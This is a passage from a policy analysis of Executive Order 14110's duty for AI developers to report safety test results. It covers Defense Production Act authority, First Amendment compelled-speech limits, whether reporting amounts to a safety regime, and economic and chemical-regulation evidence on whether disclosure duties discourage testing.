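The full definition does appear in a critic's brief. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and history. She accepted that section 705 is broad and would give a president "significant discretion" over reporting by AI developers. Her argument against the order runs roughly as follows:

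1. Section 705 covers only information that helps to administer the Act, so a report must serve the Act's purposes.
2. Those purposes concern the availability of critical goods and services for national defense, which the Act confines to tangible areas with immediate or foreseeable threats.
3. Presidents have historically used the Act to deal with production and supply problems.
4. The order's reporting duty addressed general social harms and speculative risks, and the information seemed meant for future regulation.
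5. Courts would examine the President's claim of authority for themselves, and might want clearer permission from Congress for something this significant.

Mehra supports the point about purpose with Chamber of Commerce v. Reich, in which a federal appeals court wanted a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the purposes of the procurement statute behind it. The government could accept that point and still rely on the 2003 sentence, which makes industry studies a legitimate use of section 705 in themselves, even if officials conclude that they don't need to do anything.

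Mehra reads "national defense" more narrowly than the Act defines it. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure covers systems "whether physical or cyber-based", including those vital to public health. Emergency preparedness covers events caused by people, which Mehra herself takes to include terrorism and sabotage. A biological attack planned with a model's help would surely qualify, and preparing for it means acting before it happens. She is right that the definition doesn't cover every harm from AI. Job losses or biased hiring software would be very hard to fit within it.

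Mehra's history is accurate but mostly concerns powers other than section 705. Her examples are of presidents directing production: Eisenhower expanded mining, Ford sped up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump had companies make ventilators. Section 705 surveys routinely collect what she calls "abstract knowledge". She also objects that AI isn't in short supply. Priority orders do depend on a finding that a material is scarce and critical, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705 has no such requirement, and officials may use a survey to find out whether there's a shortage.

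The Act's mission creep began long before the government applied it to AI. The 1950 definition of national defense covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" that lets both parties subsidise favoured industries. But Congress made much of the expansion itself, and a president who relies on the wider definition is using the law as amended.

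Mehra's evidence about the order's aims is mixed. She quotes the order's general statements of purpose and principle on fraud, discrimination, displaced workers and labelling AI-generated content, but the reporting clause concerned models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or evading human control. Her suspicion that officials wanted the information for future regulation is harder to dismiss. The Bureau published its defence-industry reasons more than ten months after Biden signed the order, and a sceptical judge might have thought it had chosen them to justify reports it already wanted.

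In considering how courts would react, Mehra cites Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. She also cites the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency a power of great economic or political significance without saying so clearly. She concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency rules, not presidential orders, and that she has no dollar figures for the cost. Even if the Bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year were ten times too low, it would be weak evidence of economic significance. The evidence of political significance is stronger, since state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024.

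She also thinks an order aimed at specific foreign threats could require companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, and even require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks. The second requirement would create a duty to run tests, which Biden's order never did. Her objection is therefore mainly to the order's purpose. It applies as much to compute facts as to test results, so it gives little support to a critic who wants to keep the compute notice and drop the reporting of test results.

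The statute probably covered questions about plans, security measures and reliability tests. Requests for results on biological and cyber risks also seem defensible, especially under the full definition. The catch-all topic is much harder to defend. Mehra had no court ruling on the order to cite in January 2025, and Trump revoked the order that month, so it appears no judge ever decided the matter.

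### Whether reporting is compelled speech

Even if Congress had clearly authorised the reports, a company could have objected under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are most tolerant of required disclosures in commercial settings when the information is purely factual and uncontroversial, and much stricter when the government makes a company express an opinion.

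That mattered in X Corp. v. Bonta (2024). California required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment, because describing how a company defines hate speech meant taking a position on a contested political subject. California later settled and agreed not to enforce those parts.

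A few weeks earlier, the same court had decided a case closer to safety reporting. NetChoice v. Bonta (2024) concerned a California law that made online businesses assess the risk of harm to children and give the assessment to the state on request. The state argued that the assessments were confidential, but the court applied the First Amendment anyway. So confidentiality under section 705(d) wouldn't by itself defeat a compelled-speech claim. The judges also wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks from a service might be acceptable. They objected to this duty because the risk was children's exposure to speech the state disfavoured.

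By that reasoning, most of what the order required looks fairly safe. The number of operations is a fact, even if the developer has to estimate it. So is a result such as "the model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks". A statement that the remaining risk is acceptable is a judgement, but it concerns what a product can do, so a court might treat it more like an engineering opinion than a political one. The subject most open to challenge is influence on "real or virtual events", because testing how well a model persuades people could require a company to decide which messages count as harmful. The catch-all has a similar weakness where it requires a company to say which "activities or risks" present national security concerns.

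Later cases point in roughly the same direction. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but refused to block a companion law on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. The judges gave no reasons, so the decision is only weak evidence that courts treat reporting risks differently from reporting facts. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to block a California law, challenged by the AI company xAI, that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The judge reasoned in part that the law didn't require xAI to give opinions about the data. That ruling was preliminary and concerned facts for publication, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a confidential account of a model's dangers.

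### The Act since 2025

A later president could use section 705 again for AI reports, provided the Act is in force. Congress has recently extended it for months at a time. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025 and lapsed from October to November, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A November law extended it to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and the annual defence authorisation act then extended it to 30 September 2026 (updated edition, 2026).

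Trump signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the law extended. Under the bill, the Defense Production Act continues until the stopgap ends on 11 December, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. By early December, the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap to 31 March, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). That stopgap might also extend the Act.

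If the Act lapses again, the government might not immediately lose its power to collect information, because Section 705 is available while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But Congress didn't include Section 705 among the few sections it exempted from expiry, so a lawyer could argue that the two-year extension expires with it. The U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President* gives the president an almost identical power for administering several chapters of defence industrial-base law. The government could therefore probably still conduct ordinary surveys, but it's unclear whether that power would cover AI safety results.

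The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, a bill before Congress, would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but as of mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The bill would restrict priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters, and change the definition of national defense to emphasise public health events. The new definition would strengthen the case for asking about biological risks.

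## When does a duty to report test results become a safety regime?

Critics of Executive Order 14110 had another complaint, which didn't depend on the Defense Production Act. They thought that making companies report test results amounted to regulating the safety of their models. No single critic set out the whole argument, but several of them supplied parts of it, and the parts fit together like this:

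1. A company can't report results without running tests, so a duty to report results is really a duty to test.
2. Official guidance decides which tests count.
3. Officials can ask follow-up questions until they get what they want.
4. Companies change how they build and release models to avoid filing a bad report.
5. The reporting duty therefore regulates safety, although Congress never voted for that.

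In February 2024, twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the order required companies "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations" and report the results. Chilson (2024) quoted their letter when addressing a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*. He had been chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and headed AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. He called the tests "government-established" and thought the order would push companies to adopt the government's quality controls for ordinary commercial products. The Mercatus Center also described the order as imposing both testing and reporting requirements.

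Others at the hearing treated the order as more than a duty to report, according to the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). The chairwoman, Nancy Mace, objected to companies having to hand over test results and accused the administration of "gatekeeping". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute saw a shift from a "permissionless" approach to a "permissioned" one. Gerald Connolly, the order's main defender on the subcommittee, quoted an earlier witness's line that "Brakes help you drive faster" and praised the country's record of making rules for new industries. He didn't argue that the order only collected information.

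The trade associations worried that the Bureau of Industry and Security would ask too much and keep changing its questions, but they didn't conclude that it was regulating safety.

### How well the premises hold up

The order's text covered only tests a company had already run, so the claim that reporting presupposes testing misreads it. A large developer might still have felt pressure to test, especially if it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would. That pressure would not be a legal duty, so the argument depends on whether companies actually change their conduct to avoid a bad report.

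There is better evidence that follow-up questions put pressure on companies for more. Under the Bureau's 2024 proposal, a company had to keep resubmitting its answers until the Bureau considered them complete. This meant the Bureau could insist on a full account of a weak testing programme, but not on a stronger programme. The choice of questions could still imply that companies were expected to have certain practices. SIIA's complaints about how the survey treated pauses and external evaluators suggest that its members thought the survey assumed safety practices they didn't follow. A company without a policy on pausing would have to say so, and somebody there would probably suggest adopting one before the next quarter.

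The industry wasn't especially alarmed by this. CCIA took for granted that the rule was about safety, and began its comment by supporting the Bureau's efforts to ensure that models "operate in a safe and reliable manner".

Whether companies would change their conduct is mostly guesswork. Chilson expected them to adopt official quality controls, and Mace feared they would give up or move abroad. Heim and Koessler expected and welcomed more testing. None of them named a company that had done any of this, and outsiders can't check because the survey answers are confidential.

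A bare compute notification can also change conduct, since a developer could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to avoid the paperwork. If every rule that affects behaviour is a safety regime, then so is this notification, and the critics lose the distinction they need between it and a duty to report test results.

### NIST's guidance as an implied standard

When Chilson called the tests "government-established", he was referring to red-teaming guidance that NIST had yet to write. The order required NIST to establish "appropriate procedures and processes" for red-teaming, to promote consensus industry standards. NIST also had to begin work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and help provide testbeds, which are facilities for running such tests. The Department of Energy had to develop its own tools for evaluating nuclear, chemical and biological threats, among others. The sections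 that set out this work didn't require private developers to use any of it.

NIST's guidance would have mattered because the reporting clause was to cover red-teaming "based on" it. On the most natural reading, a company would have reported the tests that followed NIST's methods and could have left out the rest. A company that ignored NIST would then have had less to report, which is an odd way to impose a standard. But a company that wanted to look responsible would have had a good reason to run NIST-style tests, since officials might not see any others.

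The drafters did plan to make some other guidance binding. Section 4.3 told the Secretary of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Other officials then had to take steps to "mandate such guidelines, or appropriate portions thereof". The order contained no such step for red-teaming, which suggests that the drafters intended the red-teaming guidance to stay voluntary. But critics can also cite Section 4.3 to show how quickly voluntary guidance can become binding, since it allowed 180 days to write the infrastructure guidelines and 240 more to begin making them mandatory, or about 14 months in total.

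NIST probably wouldn't have standardised the tests very much. Its 2024 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, left enough open that METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous capabilities, suggested expanding the guidance on capability elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out everything a model can do. A tester who gives a model a code interpreter and 100 attempts at each problem will find more capabilities than a tester who asks it once. If guidance doesn't specify these choices, two companies can both follow it and report results that nobody can compare.

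The Bureau's survey may have done more to standardise tests than NIST did. Its questions covered general benchmarks, and a company that sees a benchmark on an official form knows to run it. SIIA warned, however, that the benchmarks were imperfect and that companies might game them. By then the Bureau had dropped the link to NIST from its proposed rule. NIST's influence on the reports was therefore probably greatest in October 2023, when it was only formal because the guidance did not yet exist.

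Chilson's best argument about guidance is that the FTC and the courts can give voluntary standards legal force. The FTC often relies on established best practices when it decides whether a company that suffered a data breach behaved unfairly. If a company claims to follow a standard and doesn't, the FTC may also have a case for deception. Courts could adopt NIST's testing standards as the standard of care in injury lawsuits, so that a developer that skipped the tests would look negligent. These risks are real, but they would be just as great if NIST published its guidance and no company had to report anything, so they are a reason to be wary of the guidance, not the reporting requirement.

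### Five tests

A safety regime is more usefully defined by what the law makes a company do than by the law's effects, because a definition based on effects includes too much. Five questions help to separate a safety regime from a duty to supply information.

1. Does the law compel testing? Executive Order 14110 didn't. Officials could punish a wilful refusal to answer but not a failure to test.

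2. Does it prescribe the method? The order did so only indirectly, through guidance that NIST hadn't finished. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give an example of a clear prescription: a rule that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol. The order was well short of that.

3. Is there a pass mark? There was none. The order mentioned measures taken "to meet safety objectives" but didn't define the objectives, so a company could describe its own.

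4. Does a bad result have consequences? The order attached none. The Bureau's explanation of its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) did describe one possible consequence, because officials would use reports to decide which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence. A poor report could therefore have cost a developer military business, though it could still have sold the model to everyone else.

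5. Is the result public? Not normally, since section 705(d) kept answers confidential, so customers, investors and journalists couldn't punish a company for a result that the law left alone.

Whether a law compels testing and whether failing has consequences matter more than whether the law prescribes a test method. A law that compels testing is a safety regime even if it leaves everything else to the company. A pass mark decides which models people can use only if failing it has consequences. Prescribing the method is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety regime. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, while regulators closely monitor how developers comply. That would clearly be a safety regime, although it prescribes almost no method. A law could also specify a test in great detail but let companies choose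 whether to run it.

The order amounted to a duty to supply information, with some added pressure from the prospect of official guidance, the survey's questions and possible military customers. This went further than a compute notification, but no company had to prove anything before it released a model, so Thierer's phrase "guilty until proven innocent" doesn't describe it.

### A developer with nothing to report

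Suppose a new company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, releases it without any red-teaming, and answers the Bureau's question about results with "no tests run". If that answer is true, the company has complied, and the Bureau couldn't return the form as incomplete.

The Bureau could ask for clarification, and the company would have a week to reply. Under the proposed rule's catch-all topic, officials could also ask what the company knew about its model's dangers and why it decided release was safe. These questions would be uncomfortable, but the company could lawfully answer all of them by saying it had not looked.

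Seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 to red-team their models. If one of them reported that it had done no red-teaming, it would comply with the reporting duty, but it would also have told one part of the government that it broke a public promise. On Chilson's account of the FTC's practice, that might support a deception case. Section 705 doesn't clearly stop the Bureau from sharing the report with another agency, though nobody has tested this. The reporting duty could therefore make an existing promise easier to enforce, but it wouldn't give officials the same leverage over a new company that had promised nothing.

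Officials who received a report of "no tests run" would still learn that nobody at the company had checked a very large model for dangerous capabilities, and they could offer to test it themselves. But a company that runs no tests has much less to report than one that tests carefully, so the duty may discourage testing.

To rule out the answer "no tests run", a law has to require tests. Adding that requirement would only slightly change the order's wording, but it would turn the order into a safety regime.

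### An alarming result and an agency that can't act on it

Suppose another company's testers find that its unreleased model gives non-experts useful help with a dangerous pathogen in 30 of 100 attempts. The company reports this truthfully and says it still plans to release the model next month.

The order gave the Commerce Department no power to stop the release. Officials could ask what safeguards the company had added, warn other agencies, keep the model out of military products or fund defences against the threat. The Bureau also administers export controls and might consider them in response to the report, but it would need grounds under that separate body of law. None of these steps would prevent an ordinary release in the United States. Because the rule worked on a quarterly cycle, the Bureau might not see the test result until after the release.

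It's also hard to say how alarming 30 out of 100 is without knowing what the same people could find elsewhere. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) looked at a much-publicised 2023 study in which students used chatbots to learn how one might start a pandemic, and found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. That comparison is old, and current models are far more capable, but officials would still need to know what a model adds to existing sources. The order set no pass mark, so it didn't say what officials should compare a result with.

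The critics' case is probably strongest here. A senior official who reads the report will want to call the company. If the official asks for a delay, the request would have no legal force, but a company that hopes for federal contracts might not feel free to refuse. Without a pass mark, the company can't know in advance which results will prompt a call. A formal safety regime would at least tell the company what it had to achieve and let it challenge a decision in court, while a reporting duty that works through informal pressure does neither.

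Supporters of the duty can answer that it still helps for officials to know about the danger, because they can then ask Congress for the power to act and show why they need it. The company must also describe its safeguards alongside the result, and few executives would want to report that they have none. This may well change what the company does, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

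### Four instruments and what each would need

Much of the argument about Executive Order 14110 confuses different regulatory tools. Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Roughly, disclosure requires a company to hand over information, registration puts the company or its model on an official list, licensing requires the company to wait for permission, and auditing has someone else check what the company did. The order's requirement to report test results was a form of disclosure, while its requirement to report training plans and the ownership of weights was closer to registration. The order did not require licences for models or audits of the test results.

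Guha and colleagues worry that disclosure laws may require information nobody can collect, and that agencies may lack the expertise to verify what they receive. Registration criteria may not track risk, which is the usual objection to compute thresholds. Licensing requires standards that make sense however people use the model, and the process may favour established companies. Audits can be effective, but they are expensive and depend on the auditor's independence.

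Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-wrote both the paper and the 2023 proposal for a national registry, so the paper's doubts about registration don't come only from opponents of the idea.

Turning the order into a licence would take a lot of work. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter account of the same research, explains that licensing needs a dedicated agency and either eligibility criteria or standards for evaluating models before release. Setting these up would take months or years. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment doesn't rule out model licensing, but that policymakers also have to consider whether an agency has the authority to license models and how its decisions would be reviewed.

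Some objections to licensing therefore don't apply to reporting. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* argues that a government certificate would give a false sense of security, because developers can't predict or eliminate their models' failures. It adds that start-ups would struggle with compliance costs that OpenAI or Anthropic could absorb. A confidential report certifies nothing, so it can't give the public that false sense of security. Start-ups that train below the compute threshold don't have to file one.

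The order does have one weakness, which is that no one is in place to check the answers. On Guha and colleagues' analysis, an agency might just as easily collect results it couldn't verify or interpret as gain the excessive control over models that the critics feared.

### Why a compute threshold can lead to safety questions

The main reply to the critics is that the order was indeed about safety, but used the compute threshold as intended. If compute is an initial filter, as Heim and Koessler argue, then the threshold's purpose is to identify which developers to ask about safety.

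The filter argument is a good reply to the objection that test results didn't belong in a report triggered by compute. But it doesn't settle how far the closer look may go, because someone could use it to justify an inspection or a licence equally as well as a questionnaire.

Some supporters want to go further. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes how existing reporting duties could grow as models become more dangerous. Notices of training runs could lead to compulsory risk assessments and eventually to official approval before training. Descriptions of security measures could become security standards. Shared test results could lead to independent testing and then to what he calls "release gate regulation", in which officials decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model and can require more tests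 or safeguards first.

Belfield's plan moves from reports to permission, so the critics didn't invent that idea. But he presents it as a proposal, with reasons for each step, and the last step needs a power to refuse permission that the order didn't contain. Guha and colleagues treat the risk of "ballooning" scope as a problem for all the main proposals for regulating AI, so it isn't specific to reporting test results.

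NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, has raised a similar worry about presidents of both parties. It called Biden's order "red tape" on the day he signed it (The Washington Times, 2023). In June 2026, Trump signed an order seeking voluntary government review of new models for up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). NetChoice supported his wider agenda but warned that a later administration could misuse the order's powers, its vagueness and the precedent it set.

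The worry about precedent is reasonable, but it would also apply to a minimal notice. Even Hadfield and colleagues' short registration form could have become a foundation for licensing. Removing test results would still leave the government with a list of the largest models and their developers, and a licensing system would start with such a list. A clause barring officials from using the reports to block a release would address the worry more directly than a shorter form.

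## Does a duty to report test results discourage testing?

A company could comply with Executive Order 14110 by truthfully reporting that it had run no tests. The order therefore gave developers a reason not to test, because skipping a test was the easiest way to avoid reporting a result that officials might react badly to. Economists have studied the same problem among companies that sell risky products and people who sell houses with hidden defects. An American chemicals law with the same gap also provides some evidence.

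### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test a new model for dangerous capabilities. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars:

- the test costs c = 1
- the chance of an alarming result is p = 0.2
- learning of the danger is worth B = 10 to the developer, which can fix the model before somebody else finds the problem
- reporting the result costs the developer L = 8, through lost contracts, legal exposure and delay

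With no reporting duty, the expected benefit of testing is pB = 0.2 × 10 = 2. This is more than the cost of 1, so the developer tests. With a reporting duty, the expected benefit is p(B − L) = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. This is less than the cost, so the developer doesn't test.

Testing would now lose the company $0.6 million on average, so it would test again if the expected penalty for not testing were higher than that. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If officials catch one offender in ten, the fine would have to be more than $6 million, far above the $10,000 maximum under section 705.

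In this example the duty makes things worse, because the developer no longer learns of a danger it would otherwise have discovered, and officials still don't learn of it.

The result depends on how much a developer expects to lose by reporting. Rearranging p(B − L) > c gives L < B − c/p. Here B − c/p is $5 million, so a developer that expects to lose less than that still tests. Suppose ten companies face the same choice, and six expect to lose $3 million by reporting while four expect to lose $8 million. Without the duty, all ten test and find two dangerous models on average, which they can keep to themselves. With the duty, only six test. On average, they report 1.2 dangerous models to officials, and 0.8 go undiscovered. The duty could still be worthwhile if officials can do much more about a danger than the developer can. It might not have been under the American order, which gave officials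 no power to stop a release.

The biggest omission from this calculation is the commercial value of a good result. The test finds nothing alarming 80% of the time, and the developer can then show the result to customers, insurers and military buyers. A good result worth $0.75 million would add $0.6 million to the expected benefit of testing (0.8 × $0.75 million), and $0.75 million isn't much for a company that can afford such a large training run. If a good result is worth more than that, the developer tests despite the duty to report.

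Developers also run many tests for reasons unrelated to safety. A company that wants to sell a model for finding software vulnerabilities has to measure how well it finds them, and officials can use the same score to help assess the risk of cyberattacks. Few customers want a model that can help make biological weapons, so developers are probably more tempted to skip tests for that ability.

### What the economic models predict

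*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses firms that don't know how much harm their products will cause but can pay to find out. This cost differs between firms. Consumers know the average harm, but not how harmful a particular product is or whether the firm has checked. A firm that has checked can prove what it found.

If disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good test results and hide bad ones. Consumers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because some silent firms don't know how harmful their products are. If disclosure is mandatory, consumers assume that a silent firm hasn't tested its product, and they expect average harm.

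Mandatory disclosure therefore weakens the incentive to test in two ways. Firms can no longer hide bad results, and those that don't test are no longer suspected of hiding them. The second effect would probably apply to AI reports too. If officials trust developers to report what they find, they will be less suspicious of a developer that reports running no tests.

An example with the linear demand curve from the paper's appendix shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the price consumers will pay for a harmless product starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each unit sold, and production is free. If consumers expect harm of h per unit, the firm's maximum profit is (10 − h)²/4. The true harm is either 0 or 4, with equal probability.

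Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 25 if the product is harmless and 9 if it isn't, or 17 on average. A firm that doesn't test earns 16, because consumers expect harm of 2, so the test result is worth 1 to the firm. Under voluntary disclosure the result is worth at least 4.5. Half the time the firm can announce that the product is harmless and earn 25, instead of the 16 or less it would earn by staying silent. The other half of the time it says nothing and is no worse off than if it hadn't tested. A firm whose test costs 3 would therefore run it only under voluntary disclosure.

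Polinsky and Shavell also prove that, with linear demand, information is worth twice as much to society as to a firm under mandatory disclosure. In the example, it is worth 1 to the firm and 2 to society, so society would benefit from a test costing 1.5 that the firm wouldn't run.

They found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off overall, but they couldn't find a simple rule for when each is better. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of whatever firms know, but firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary.

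The results stay the same if a firm pays for harm only when it was careless. Under strict liability, where the firm pays for all harm regardless of care, the two disclosure rules have the same effect on testing because consumers know they will be compensated and don't need to worry about the risk.

Shavell had earlier viewed mandatory disclosure more favourably. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) argues that voluntary disclosure leads people to acquire too much information before a sale, and that mandatory disclosure is desirable when the seller acquires the information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain this with a house that might have underground water beneath it. A seller who can keep a bad survey secret has an extra reason to hire a surveyor, because only good news will affect the price, and some surveys are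 then a waste of money. A duty to disclose can therefore reduce testing without causing a loss, because a seller who must pass on the findings hires a surveyor only when the information is worth its cost.

Shavell's result holds only if the buyer and seller start out equally informed and the seller has all the bargaining power. Bar-Gill and Porat drop the first condition. If sellers already suspect a problem, and a buyer who knew about it could fix it, then under mandatory disclosure the sellers of the worst houses don't investigate, because they would rather have buyers mistake them for sellers of better houses.

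An AI developer is closer to this position, because its staff will have used a model for weeks and have some idea of what it can do. In the worked example, suspicion instead encourages testing. A developer that thinks an alarming result is more than 50% likely tests despite the reporting duty, because it gains more from fixing the danger than it loses by reporting it. But if it would lose more by reporting than it would gain from the fix, it won't test, however strongly it suspects a danger.

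These models don't fit AI reporting very closely. In them, buyers see the disclosed results and pay less for a risky product. A report under the American order would have gone to a government office in confidence, so how much it hurt the developer would have depended mostly on what officials did next. A pandemic or a cyberattack could also harm people who aren't the developer's customers. The models leave out this harm, so they probably understate how much the public gains from testing.

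Bar-Gill and Porat point out that voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory if a buyer can ask whether the seller investigated and found bad news, and the law requires a truthful answer. Similarly, a compute notification would discourage testing as much as a duty to report results if officials could follow it with compulsory questions about known dangers.

### Evidence from chemical companies

Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the provision was a response to manufacturers being slow to disclose dangers, such as evidence that vinyl chloride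 caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

The duty begins only once a company has the information. GAO (2005), the audit office that works for Congress, found that the Act didn't require companies to test new chemicals before submitting them for EPA's review, unless EPA had issued a specific test rule. It also found that companies generally didn't test voluntarily.

That is what the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that section 8(e) was the cause, because toxicity tests cost money and companies might have skipped them anyway. The reporting duty didn't stop all research. EPA has received more than 20,000 substantial-risk submissions since 1977, though some concern worker deaths and injuries rather than tests.

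Better evidence comes from a dispute about old studies. In recent enforcement cases, EPA had found that some companies were wrongly discounting serious results. If an animal study showed tumours, for example, a company might weigh it against other evidence and decide not to report it. Companies complained that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from auditing past studies and reporting them.

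EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered companies a one-time deal in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that registered by 2 May 1991 would search its files and hand over every reportable study it had failed to submit. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. A company with 167 unreported animal studies would reach the limit and pay nothing for any further study. In return, EPA gave up any other civil claim under section 8(e) over those studies. It also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not register.

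Each study a company submitted under the deal counted as a violation, and EPA could hold it against the company in a later section 8(e) case. EPA later let companies with a large volume of records ask for more time (EPA 1991).

The companies' complaint is useful evidence because they faced the incentive themselves. They told their regulator that penalties for unreported findings discouraged them from checking their own files. They also wanted lower penalties, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But EPA took the problem seriously enough to set the penalties in advance and cap them.

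The programme could recover existing studies but couldn't count the tests that companies never ran, and that count would be the best measure of how much the duty to report discouraged testing. The programme is relevant to AI mainly because companies can avoid learning what their tests found, as well as avoid testing. A developer with thousands of unread test transcripts is in a similar position to a chemical company with a filing cabinet of old studies.

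EPA told companies not to discount serious toxic effects in a chemical still under development just because they believed nobody was exposed to it. An equivalent AI rule would cover tests on unreleased models. Officials would learn of dangers sooner, but developers would have a reason to delay their most sensitive tests.

### Evidence from AI developers

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results "may deter some developers from conducting rigorous safety tests". They give no example of a developer that tested less. They also suggest that mandatory reporting could improve safety by deterring companies from compromising it to speed up development. Both claims are predictions, as is Heim and Koessler's view that the American order would encourage testing.

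What happened under the order can't show whether a duty to report discourages testing. Companies that had promised the White House to red-team their models might have kept testing because of that promise, and if they tested less, outsiders couldn't tell because the survey answers were confidential. A proper study would compare the amount of testing above and below the compute threshold, before and after the duty began, but the sample would be tiny because so few companies are above the threshold.

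A large developer seems unlikely to stop testing altogether, because a good result is valuable and having none would be embarrassing. It is more plausible that developers would test the most sensitive subjects less thoroughly, which would be much harder to spot.

### Making it safer to look

The most direct remedy is a duty to test. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, requiring disclosure would not discourage testing. But regulators don't know enough to do this. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of bicycle brakes, which American manufacturers had to test for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

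The worked example has the same problem once the developer can choose between two tests. Suppose a cheap test costs 0.2 and detects only a quarter of dangerous models, so its chance of an alarming result is 0.05. With no duties at all, the developer prefers the full test, which gains it 1 on average, compared with 0.3 for the cheap one. With the reporting duty and an expected penalty of 0.7 for not testing, the full test loses 0.6 and the cheap test loses 0.1, so the developer chooses the cheap one. Officials then receive a reassuring report 95% of the time, but about 16% of the models in those reports are dangerous. The penalty leads the developer back to the full test only if officials can tell the two tests apart.

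A safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish a company for what it discloses, instead reduces what the company loses by reporting. EPA has run one for environmental violations since 1995. Under its policy, a company that finds a violation through a voluntary audit, promptly discloses it and corrects it pays no gravity-based penalty (the part of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was). If the company finds the violation voluntarily but without an audit, EPA cuts that part by 75%. In the worked example, the company would run the test if a safe harbour reduced L from 8 to below 5.

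A safe harbour could backfire if it were too broad. Suppose the developer gains 10 by learning of a danger, and 6 of that comes from avoiding lawsuits over later harm. If the safe harbour blocked those lawsuits too, B would fall to 4 and pB to 0.8, and the developer wouldn't test even with no reporting duty. So the protection should cover the consequences of reporting a danger, but not the harm from leaving it in place. EPA's policy does this fairly well, because a company must correct the violation to benefit.

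Confidentiality also reduces L, but mainly the part that comes from customers, investors and the press, because companies still care what officials think of them. It gives chemical companies limited help because EPA's *Basic Information* says the agency makes toxicity results from section 8(e) notices public. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act protects companies better and doesn't stop them from publishing their own good results.

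Officials could also ask for results after a model's release. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a rule under which a seller must disclose bad news only after the contract is final. They find that it encourages more investigation than mandatory disclosure before the sale, but less than voluntary disclosure. Under a similar rule for AI, developers would worry less about delays, but officials could not warn anyone before release.

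Kolt and colleagues combine several of these ideas. Under their proposal, details of training runs, including compute, would go only to government, while test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive information from others only if it contributed its own.

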